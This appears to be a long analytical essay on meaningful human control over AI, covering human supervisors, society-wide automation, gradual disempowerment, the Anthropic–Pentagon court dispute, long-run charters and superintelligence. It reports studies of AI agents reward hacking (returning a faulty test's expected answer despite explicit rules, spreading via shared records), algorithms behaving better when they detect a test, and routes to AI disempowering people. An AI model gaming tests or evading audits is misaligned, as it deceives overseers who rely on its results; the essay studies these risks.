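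Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft Act, took a position between Green and the defenders. He argued that people are not always reliable monitors of AI, so the law should rely on them only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This seems the best answer to Green's objection, because it keeps human oversight where it works and stops agencies from using unproven oversight to justify an algorithm. But rare disasters leave little evidence either way, so an agency might never be able to show that oversight works for the most dangerous systems. It would then have to limit what those systems can do instead of relying on someone to catch their mistakes.

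### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need enough time to form their own view, and no fixed number of seconds guarantees that. The crew of a ship's gun need very little time if they settled the difficult questions beforehand, but even an hour is no use to an officer who can see only the machine's conclusion. Whether supervisors have enough time depends mostly on how many cases they have. An organisation that doubles the output of its machines should therefore either add reviewers or decide openly which cases nobody will review. He and colleagues recommend the latter to software companies. For air strikes, it is safer to limit the number of targets to the number that people can properly examine.

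The information has to include something the machine did not produce. Reviewers who see only a recommendation and a confidence score can judge whether the recommendation sounds plausible, but today's AI errors usually sound plausible too. To review a target, they need the images and reports, their dates, and any evidence against the machine's conclusion. It probably also helps if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Explanations from the machine are less dependable. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing people the AI's record of successes and failures in each subject, which would help them know when to be suspicious.

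A skilled supervisor can do the task, or at least check it, and knows how AI goes wrong. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners. But people acquire such experience by doing the work themselves, and they will do less of it as machines take over. Where the machine is already better than any person, a supervisor cannot check its answer by working out a better one, and has to rely on tests, independent systems and what happens afterwards. Lewis considers checking the results more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because an army that never checks cannot learn from its mistakes.

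Finally, supervisors need the authority to refuse without penalty. An officer who may reject any target but has to explain each rejection to an impatient commander has less authority than the rules suggest, and so does a bank employee whose bonus depends on following the software. Supervisors should also be able to slow the work down when they can't keep up, which they can't do if they only have the power to reject individual cases. They also need to know what they are supposed to stop. EU Policy Lab found that professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

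An organisation can test whether its supervisors have all this by mixing some wrong recommendations in with the real ones, as the researchers did with the radiologists. An air force would have to do this in an exercise with no weapons connected. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, their approval of the real recommendations gives very little assurance that those are right.

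## Can a whole society have meaningful human control over AI?

A society has meaningful human control over AI only if its people can direct the combined effects of the AI systems they use, and answer for those effects. Controlling each system separately does not guarantee this, because even well-controlled systems can together produce a result that nobody chose. Several writers have tried to extend the standard from single machines to whole societies, but so far they have explained how a population could set limits for one system more clearly than how it could limit the combined effects of many.

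### Ten years of reasonable decisions

Suppose every firm in a country automates a tenth of its remaining jobs each year. A firm with 1,000 jobs automates 100 of them in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. After *n* years, 0.9^*n* of the original jobs remain, which is about 59% after five years and 35% after ten. The example leaves out the new kinds of jobs that a real economy would also create.

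Each firm's directors know what the software can do, test it before relying on it, and accept that they will have to answer for its mistakes. The software responds to reasons they endorse, such as cutting prices or sparing staff dangerous work, and they would remove it if it began to treat customers badly. Every step therefore meets the tracking and tracing conditions.

Now suppose most people in the country, including most directors, would rather have kept 60% of the jobs. Firms could have achieved this by automating 5% of their jobs a year instead of 10%. But the preference has no effect, because nobody decides the total. A director who slowed down alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals and save very few jobs. The total therefore does not track a reason that most people share.

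The total fails the tracing condition for a less obvious reason. Any director could do the multiplication and see where the country was heading, so the necessary understanding is available. But no director has authority over other firms, and it would be unfair to hold any one director responsible for what happened to jobs across the country.

A government could step in, but a rule for individual firms might not help. If the law barred each firm from automating more than a tenth of its jobs in a year, every firm in the example would comply, and only 35% of the jobs would be left after ten years.

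Waiting also makes the change harder to undo. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service workforce with an AI system that reportedly did the work of 700 people. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring staff. Klarna could change course because people who knew the work were still available. If every firm had made the same change ten years earlier, many of those people would have retired and few would have replaced them. Society might then be unable to reverse the overall change, even if someone had the authority to try.

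### Agents that cheat in company

The directors in this example at least behave as we would expect from studying them one at a time, but AI agents can behave very differently once they see one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading AI models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, and a set of tests checked its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer on the faulty test.

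Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record marked code as accepted if it had passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. When it contained only honest work, 4% did.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

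Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Cheating also spread when Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

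These results may not apply to every group of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used a single OpenAI model in the first 14, and gave the agents only programming problems with a faulty test. One of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The habit did not always last either, as none of the agents in the networks cheated on their second problem.

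Still, an inspector who tested these agents one at a time would have badly misjudged most of the teams. This problem is easier to solve than the one in the automation example. Unlike the firms, each cheating agent breaks a rule, and an inspector who tested the agents together would notice. The agents' shared record also has a designer who can change it, and the firms have no such designer. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive before then. When agents were warned about a cheat, 82% still cheated if the record had already labelled it as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Whoever decides how a system accepts work may therefore have more control over the group than anybody who supervises a single agent.

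### When institutions stop needing people

One could object that nobody chose the overall result of earlier economic changes either. When machines replaced most farm workers, no authority had decided how many farmers there should be, and few people would say that society had lost control. The farm workers' children found other jobs. Employers still had to pay them, and governments still needed their taxes and votes.

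In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could take away this kind of influence. They distinguish two ways people keep the economy, the state and culture working in their interests. People have explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicit influence because these institutions cannot function without them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. For example, a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on the troops being willing to obey.

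If AI can do all this work, institutions have less need to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. People who lose economic power can also lose political influence, and a government that pays less attention to them is less likely to restore their economic power. Institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system pursued the goals its owner gave it.

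In the automation example, the people who lost their jobs also lost the power to strike, and the government came to rely on taxing firms instead of wages. The country could therefore lose the means to reverse the change around the time its citizens started wanting to.

According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values poorly. Disempowerment could then begin while a person is still in every loop.

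A common reply is that human owners would keep the gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AI agents inside a special type of company with human owners, points out that the money from automation has to go somewhere, and adds that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If people own every firm, the argument goes, they own the profits, and a government can tax those profits and share them out.

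This reply is right that automation need not make people poor. But the owners of firms may be a small part of the population, and their control is not everybody's control. Ownership is also a legal right that somebody has to enforce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions protecting people from AI last only while the AI would lose a lot, relative to what it can produce, by breaking them. Laws could still bind the AI after people had lost their leverage, but then either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself would have to enforce them. In both cases, people's property would depend on how well somebody had aligned the AI.

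Voters may keep their influence for longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear. Pensioners no longer work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in most democracies. Norway has earned much of its income from oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. However, pensioners and Norwegians rely on human officials, judges and police officers, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a world in which AI may do those jobs. They have identified a danger, but we cannot tell from their argument how likely it is, because no country has been through that change.

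Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegation from disempowerment. People who delegate a great deal may still keep effective rights to decide, other options if the AI fails, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A country could deliberately automate 65% of its jobs, live well on the proceeds and remain in charge, depending on what its people could still change. The most worrying part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people could lose these rights, options and institutions without ever deciding to give them up.

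### Putting society in the loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) was an early attempt to widen the idea of human control. A human in the loop can correct a machine's mistakes and be held accountable for them. According to Rahwan, this is enough when everybody agrees on the goal. Passengers and airlines want the plane to land safely, so a pilot can watch the autopilot on their behalf. An algorithm that controls millions of cars is different, because what is safest for passengers may be more dangerous for pedestrians.

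For such systems, Rahwan proposed combining a human in the loop with a social contract. A society would have to agree on how to trade off conflicting values, such as security and privacy, and on who would benefit and who would be worse off. Its members would be more like voters, who can replace the people running government departments, and would not approve individual decisions.

Rahwan suggested several tools that could help a society control AI. Surveys can show what people expect, and his team's online survey had collected more than 30 million decisions about what driverless cars should do in moral dilemmas. Voting methods can combine conflicting preferences. Auditors can test an algorithm with invented cases, such as job applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail. They also have to monitor it in real use, because an algorithm might detect a test and behave better than usual.

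The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that ordinary people cannot know enough to judge most policies. Rahwan accepted much of this but replied that experts alone cannot decide what a society should value. He also observed that technology changes values, as smartphones changed people's views on privacy. This is a more serious problem for his proposal, because AI could shape the opinions that are supposed to control it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they turned it off.

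A newer proposal would involve the public earlier. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify decisions that people could make collectively about an AI system's development: whether to build it at all, which data to train it on, who labels the data and what the system should aim for. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They treat the finished system as a procedure for doing this, so that researchers can check whether it responds fairly to the people it affects. They think people should also decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get.

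Both proposals would improve control over a powerful system, but neither solves the automation problem. Rahwan did consider algorithms that allocate labour across whole economies, but in the example no single algorithm allocates the jobs, so there is no loop for society to join. The public could approve every firm's software in a fair vote without ever voting on the 35%.

The framework that Verdiesen and colleagues published in 2021 comes closer to identifying what is missing. They designed it for autonomous weapons, and it divides oversight into three layers: the technology, the people who operate it and the institutions that govern them. It splits each layer into the periods before, during and after a weapon's use, which gives nine boxes. Before a mission, for example, the United Nations might issue a mandate, commanders set rules of engagement and operators configure the weapon. Afterwards,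 the armed forces assess the damage, report on the use of weapons and inform parliament.

Verdiesen and colleagues found one gap in the academic literature, on institutional oversight *during* use. The Dutch armed forces provide this oversight through their targeting process, the kind of distributed control that Ekelhof described, but no independent institution monitors that process. They also found that lessons from a finished mission often don't reach the next mandate, because a national government reviews the mission but the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate.

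The automation example has the same empty box. Before firms automate, the law limits what directors may do, and afterwards statisticians count the remaining jobs. But while firms are automating, nobody has both the task of watching the total and the power to slow the change. The nine boxes would help a government notice this gap, but not decide what total to aim for.

### The two conditions for a society

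For a whole society, the tracking condition could require that the combined effects of AI systems change when the population changes its mind about them for good reason. The tracing condition could require identifiable institutions that understand these effects, have the authority to change them and must answer for them to the public. The authority requirement goes beyond Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording, but without it a statistics office that published an accurate forecast might satisfy the condition.

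These requirements are demanding, but societies have met something like them before. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning because of CFCs, chemicals used in products such as refrigerators and aerosols. Nobody had chosen the total damage, and no world authority existed to limit it, but governments agreed by treaty to ban CFCs, and the layer is gradually recovering.

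A government could try something similar with automation. It could publish the share of jobs automated each year, let parliament set a target, and tax automation more heavily whenever the share exceeded that target. This tax would respond to the total, unlike the rule that each firm may automate a tenth of its jobs. It might drive firms abroad, so countries might need to agree on it, as they did for CFCs. No world government could impose it on them because, as Chin and colleagues point out, humanity as a whole has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop.

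The tracking condition also has to specify whose reasons count when people disagree. Liu and Xu describe tracking as a way of finding the human will behind a system, such as that of its designers or legislators, and warn that it is not neutral between values. In a large population there may be no single will to find. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies on automation:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
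|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Fast | Slow | None |
| Older workers | Slow | None | Fast |
| Younger workers | None | Fast | Slow |

The younger workers would prefer no automation, but they would rather have fast automation, while they can still retrain, than slow. Two of the three groups prefer fast to slow, two prefer slow to none, and two prefer none to fast. Whichever policy the government chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

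This doesn't make society-wide control impossible, but it means the combined effects of AI cannot simply track "what the majority wants". They have to track the result of a procedure, such as an election or a vote in parliament, that people have reason to accept even when they lose. The procedure also needs limits, because a majority could use AI to persecute a minority. The systems would then track the majority's reasons, just as the obedient drone tracks the reasons of a commander who wants prisoners killed. Rahwan's social contract sets such limits by including fundamental rights that an AI system must respect.

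Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would better satisfy citizens' preferences in the long term, because it could leave the state more exposed to a culture that no longer served people. They recommend faster and more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.

Tracing is difficult even within one organisation. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company fired its chief executive. Chin and colleagues report that an AI tool allegedly wrote the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

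A company can do this because it attaches responsibility to an office, regardless of who made the mistake. A country could likewise make a minister answerable for the combined effects of automation. This would be fair only if the minister had good information and real power over the outcome. Some body would also need the right to question the minister. Verdiesen and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can demand an explanation and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The thousands of directors would still have to answer for their own decisions, and for any lobbying against a limit on the total.

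The effects of AI would be easier to trace if only a few companies supplied it. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies had 88% of the market for language models that businesses access through an online interface. But many organisations will make the same mistake if they rely on the same model. Such concentration also gives a few companies influence over decisions that a government may consider its own.

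### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went to court over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

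The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that President Trump banned Anthropic across the government and that Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering American lives.

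On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

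Both sides wanted humans to control the AI, but they disagreed about which humans. Claude tracks Anthropic's reasons if it refuses to help with mass surveillance, and the department's if it helps with any lawful operation. A company that can intervene to stop its model from taking part in an attack has a safeguard against misuse, but a commander who depends on the model has lost some control over the operation.

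Anthropic's control is not public control, even for people who agree with its limits, because voters did not choose its directors and cannot remove them. The limits also apply only to Anthropic's products, so the department could look for another supplier that accepts its terms.

The department has a better claim to speak for the public, since it answers to an elected president and agreed to stay within the law. On this view, a private company should not be able to veto what the law allows. But a government's wishes can differ from the public's too, which is one reason courts and legislatures check what it does. Existing laws may also fail to address what AI makes possible. They might allow officials to collect certain records because nobody expected that a machine could read all of them.

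The tracing condition is also hard to meet here. Anthropic knows more than the department about how its model can fail, while the department knows more about the operations in which it would use the model. If each left the other to worry about the consequences, there might be nobody with the understanding that tracing requires, as with the munition whose manufacturer kept the test results secret.

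The courts decided whether the government had acted within its powers, which did not require them to decide whether Americans want AI in autonomous weapons. Congress could settle that question with a law on which military uses of AI to allow, and the law would bind every supplier as well as the department. Voters who disliked the law could elect a different Congress, but they cannot vote on the terms of a contract.

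## Can the standard be applied to the long-run future?

The standard works for the long-run future if we apply it to one generation at a time. We can ask whether the people alive in a given century can direct where civilisation is heading and be held responsible for what they do to it. But no single answer covers a thousand years, because people living centuries apart will want different things, and machines that follow the wishes of some will have to ignore the wishes of others.

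### What changes over centuries

Applying the standard to the long-run future means testing whether humans control the course of events, rather than a machine or even all the machines in a country. The course of events also depends on discoveries, epidemics and the weather, and nobody has ever controlled it. Medieval kings, for example, did not choose the Industrial Revolution. If every past generation fails the test, the test cannot show what AI would change. This is Horowitz and Scharre's objection about the thrown rock.

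A comparative test avoids this problem because it requires only checking whether AI leaves people with less say than they would have had without it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) says that humanity would be "disenfranchised" if it lost whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The people we would trace the results to will also be dead. We can still blame them, but they can't explain themselves or put anything right. Institutions partly solve this by outliving their members. Governments repay debts that earlier governments took on decades before, and an office could likewise remain answerable for a machine for centuries. That would be fair only if each new holder of the office inherited the power to change the machine, because otherwise they would be answering for something they didn't start and couldn't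 stop.

Later people's reasons will differ from those of the people who built the machines. The builders' hopes for the distant future are about as distal as a reason can be on the scale from proximal to distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested a rule for cars under which the more distal reason takes priority. If machines ran a civilisation by that rule, the builders' reasons would override those of everyone alive, even centuries after the builders had died.

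### When the machine shapes the reasons

AI may also change the reasons it is supposed to track. Suppose an AI system runs the schools, selects the news and writes most of the entertainment, and after 50 years people approve of everything it does. Its behaviour matches their reasons perfectly, but perhaps only because their reasons have changed to fit its behaviour, so the match does not show that the system is tracking their reasons.

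The usual check is to ask what the system would do if people wanted something else. This system might obey them if they did, but it makes sure they never do. The driver with the hidden device could at least have tried to turn right, whereas a device that worked like this system would act on her wishes instead of her steering.

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement rules out such manipulation, but the tracing condition that replaced it concerns only responsibility for what the machine does. So neither tracking nor tracing requires that the reasons the machine follows really belong to the people who hold them. Bales notes that shaping people's preferences and beliefs is one way to exercise power over them. He does not class it as disenfranchisement, presumably because people would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

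Parents and teachers also shape what children want, so influence is not always manipulation. But most children grow up among adults who disagree with one another, and they can later learn how they were raised and reject some of it. Over a long period, the standard therefore also needs to require that people can learn how AI influences them and have sources of opinion other than that AI.

### A charter and an open future

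A generation that has just built machines able to run most of society might write a charter that gives everybody a home and an income, keeps half the land wild, and bans settlement on other planets. The founders might fear that a demagogue would one day abolish the charter, and so make it impossible to amend. The machines could then carry it out faithfully for a thousand years.

In a second future, the founders have the same machines and the same aims, but they let each generation change the rules. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years and each one drops 5% of what remains of the founders' programme. After a thousand years, or 40 generations, about 13% of the programme is left (0.95^40). Towns cover most of the old wilderness, and millions of people live on Mars.

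| | Founders | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| **Charter: tracking** | The machines follow their reasons for a thousand years. | The machines ignore their reasons whenever these conflict with the charter. |
| **Charter: tracing** | They understand the machines and accept responsibility. | They may understand the machines, but cannot fairly answer for them. |
| **Charter: regulative control** | They have it until they seal the charter. | They never have it. |
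| **Open future: tracking** | The machines follow their reasons, but less and less after they die. | The machines follow the reasons of each generation in turn. |
| **Open future: tracing** | They answer for their own choices. | Each generation answers for its own choices, if it understands the machines. |
| **Open future: regulative control** | They have it while they live. | Each generation has it in turn. |

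Even under the charter, the founders' success is not entirely clear. Suppose they kept half the land wild to save rare species, and by the year 400 the climate has changed and the species have moved. If the machines keep guarding the old boundaries, they follow the charter's wording but defeat its purpose. Moving the boundaries would serve that purpose, but the machines would then be deciding what the founders meant, and nobody alive could correct them.

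The tracing condition gives an odd result for the charter. It requires only one person with the right understanding, and the founders had it, so the machines would arguably still meet the condition in the year 900, more than 800 years after the last founder died. People living then would know whom to blame but could not prevent anything, so the charter would be much like the flood barrier that nobody can stop.

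In the open future, the founders might complain that humanity had lost control, because their aims have mostly disappeared and no generation chose the thousand-year result. No director chose the total in the automation example either, but those directors disliked it, whereas the people on Mars may be glad to be there. Whether the drift is a failure depends on why it happened. People were in control if they gave up the wilderness after learning more and arguing about it, but not if each town built on it only because it would otherwise have lost residents to its neighbours.

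The open future also has a flaw. If each generation can change every rule, the tenth can write an unamendable charter that binds the thirty after it. To keep the future open, the founders need at least one permanent rule, that no generation may take away the next one's power to change the rules. Article 79 of Germany's constitution is a rule of this kind. It forbids amendments that affect human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, although Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution.

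People must also be able to use their power to make changes without causing unacceptable harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of providing essential services afterwards. A city that gets its water from machines can vote to switch them off, but it will not do so if the taps would run dry. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) recommends that any decision to put AI in control should come with an "undo" button, and warns that some of the paths under consideration lack one. The paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who thought there must come a time when people make the last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. The founders made that decision when they sealed the charter.

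### Losing control to AI, or to a dictator

Bales describes two ways AI could disempower people besides disenfranchising them. He calls it domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and incapacitation when they undermine people's capacity to build good lives, for instance by cutting them off from food, shelter or one another.

The charter does not incapacitate anyone, since everybody has a home and an income. It does disenfranchise later generations, even though human beings wrote it. It is harder to say whether it also dominates them. Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play, but does so with their consent and for their benefit. Such a coach has power over the players without disempowering them. The founders gave the machines similar consent, but later generations were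 born under the arrangement and did not choose it.

Bales also follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in accepting that someone can dominate others without ever using their power, as a kind slaveholder does. He thinks sufficiently capable AI systems that ran the crucial military and economic systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense, however they behaved. On this view, the AI systems would dominate even a generation that happened to like the charter.

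Bales, writing in 2024, assumes for the sake of argument that AI will gain great power and asks what would follow. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI was speculative. One route he described to such power was a feedback loop in which AI helps people build better AI, and that loop has since begun. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quotes part of a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute sent to the Prime Minister in November 2026. The institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but it considered it highly uncertain how far the process would go.

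Bales mostly avoids judging whether disempowerment would be bad, but he notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from people losing democratic control of it. The difference matters a great deal for the standard, because on his definition humanity is not disenfranchised as long as some human process shapes civilisation, and a single dictator's whims would count as one. A man could rule the world for life through obedient machines, pass them on to his son, and leave everyone else with no say, and by that definition humans would be in control throughout. If an AI refused to serve the dictator and people then held elections, most people would gain control over their future even though a human had lost control of a machine.

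### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, applies the phrase "meaningful human control" to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that such control requires five properties:

- people can comprehend the system;
- they can modify its goals;
- they can set boundaries on its behaviour;
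- they can override its decisions;
- they can shut it down in an emergency.

The charter's machines lack at least three of these, because nobody can change their goals, override them or switch them off. Aguirre's definition therefore includes the regulative control that tracking and tracing leave out. But it doesn't mention whether the system responds to good reasons or whether anybody answers for the results. It also doesn't specify which people must have these powers, so the dictator's machines could have all five properties. A system whose operators never use their powers and approve whatever it proposes could also have all five.

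*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a shorter list: comprehension, instruction and control. It defines control more narrowly, as people's ability to keep or regain control of a *situation* involving an AI system, especially when they can't understand or instruct the system in the normal way. This definition suits the long-run future better, since people might lose control of a situation even if every AI system in it has an off switch.

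Aguirre argues that no superintelligence could have his five properties, for three reasons. First, control sets people against something faster and more capable, and they would eventually lose to it. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition between companies and countries works against careful safeguards.

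He illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who works at a fiftieth of the company's pace. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't wait that long for decisions, so they find ways to work around the boss. Clark, who works at Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

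Aguirre's argument is persuasive against approving decisions one by one, but it does less to show that a slow chief executive could not set the company's direction. Parliaments control armies that they can't follow hour by hour, by limiting what generals may do and replacing those who disobey. However, a parliament can question the generals and hear from other witnesses, while this chief executive knows only what the company reports. If those reports are too complicated to follow, or leave out what matters, the limits will not help much. The argument is therefore strongest where people's only source of information is the superintelligence itself.

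He allows that developers might in principle achieve control by expanding a system's abilities gradually and proving mathematically that it meets its specification, but says this would need a near-complete reversal of current practice. In *Keep the Future Human*, published earlier in 2025, he argued against building either superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

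One alternative is to build a corrigible superintelligence, meaning one that lets people correct it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that such a system would accept constraints it could overcome, so people would have regulative control only with its permission. The paper compares this with the Roman dictator, an official who received emergency powers and was supposed to give them back. The arrangement worked under certain conditions, but the powers tended to expand when any of those conditions weakened. A superintelligence would not have to seize power, since people would bring it more and more problems as they saw how well it solved them.

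### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began quarrelling publicly in November 2026 over whether people *should* keep control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to unnamed sources, some employees had come to agree that people would hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

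Executives at rival companies had been publicly supporting human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported his argument that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, that a ruler's efficiency does not justify ending self-government. Axios stood by its report.

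Amodei mainly distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he called the first "a terrible idea", which is also how Altman had described a gradual handover earlier that month. For tasks, Amodei thought that AI should often be free to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, such as AI that builds the next AI with too little supervision. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

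Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The public statements are weak evidence either way. All these companies sell AI that does more and more without supervision, and Mills reported that some AI leaders disliked talk of a handover because they feared it would feed a public backlash.

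The distinction between governing and finishing a task is useful but hard to maintain over time. Deciding who gets a loan, ranking hospital patients and drafting a regulation are all tasks. If AI does all of them and people stop checking its work, it is governing to a considerable extent, even though nobody voted for that. This is how gradual disempowerment would happen. It would help to ask of each task whether people could still take it back, and how hard that would be.

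Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, calls this a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people expect a handover because they feel it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He urged his audience to reject this consensus. The expectation could make a handover more likely, because people who think they have no choice are unlikely to look for alternatives.

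### The British proposal

On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

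The first safeguard resembles the tracking condition combined with a power to intervene, so it requires more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did. But it does not specify who "we" are. Burnham's own answer was that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. The G20 also includes governments that were not freely elected, such as those of China and Saudi Arabia. An agreement they could sign would probably have to leave open which humans keep control, and a dictator could easily comply with it.

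### Is human control worth keeping?

The argument for permanent human control rests on self-government, as it did for the flood barrier. Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose inhabitants no longer decide its direction, and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to this.

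Another, more cautious argument is that people who wrongly refuse to hand over control can change their minds later, but if they wrongly hand it over, they may never get it back. They also don't have to give up most of the benefits of AI while they wait, because a machine can design a cancer drug without having the final say over how people live.

Supporters of a conditional handover would give AI more authority once it has proved itself. Mills reports that they compare this to self-driving cars. If statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. In the same way, if AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it would lead to deaths and might be unethical. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for humanity if people had first satisfied themselves that it was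 fully aligned.

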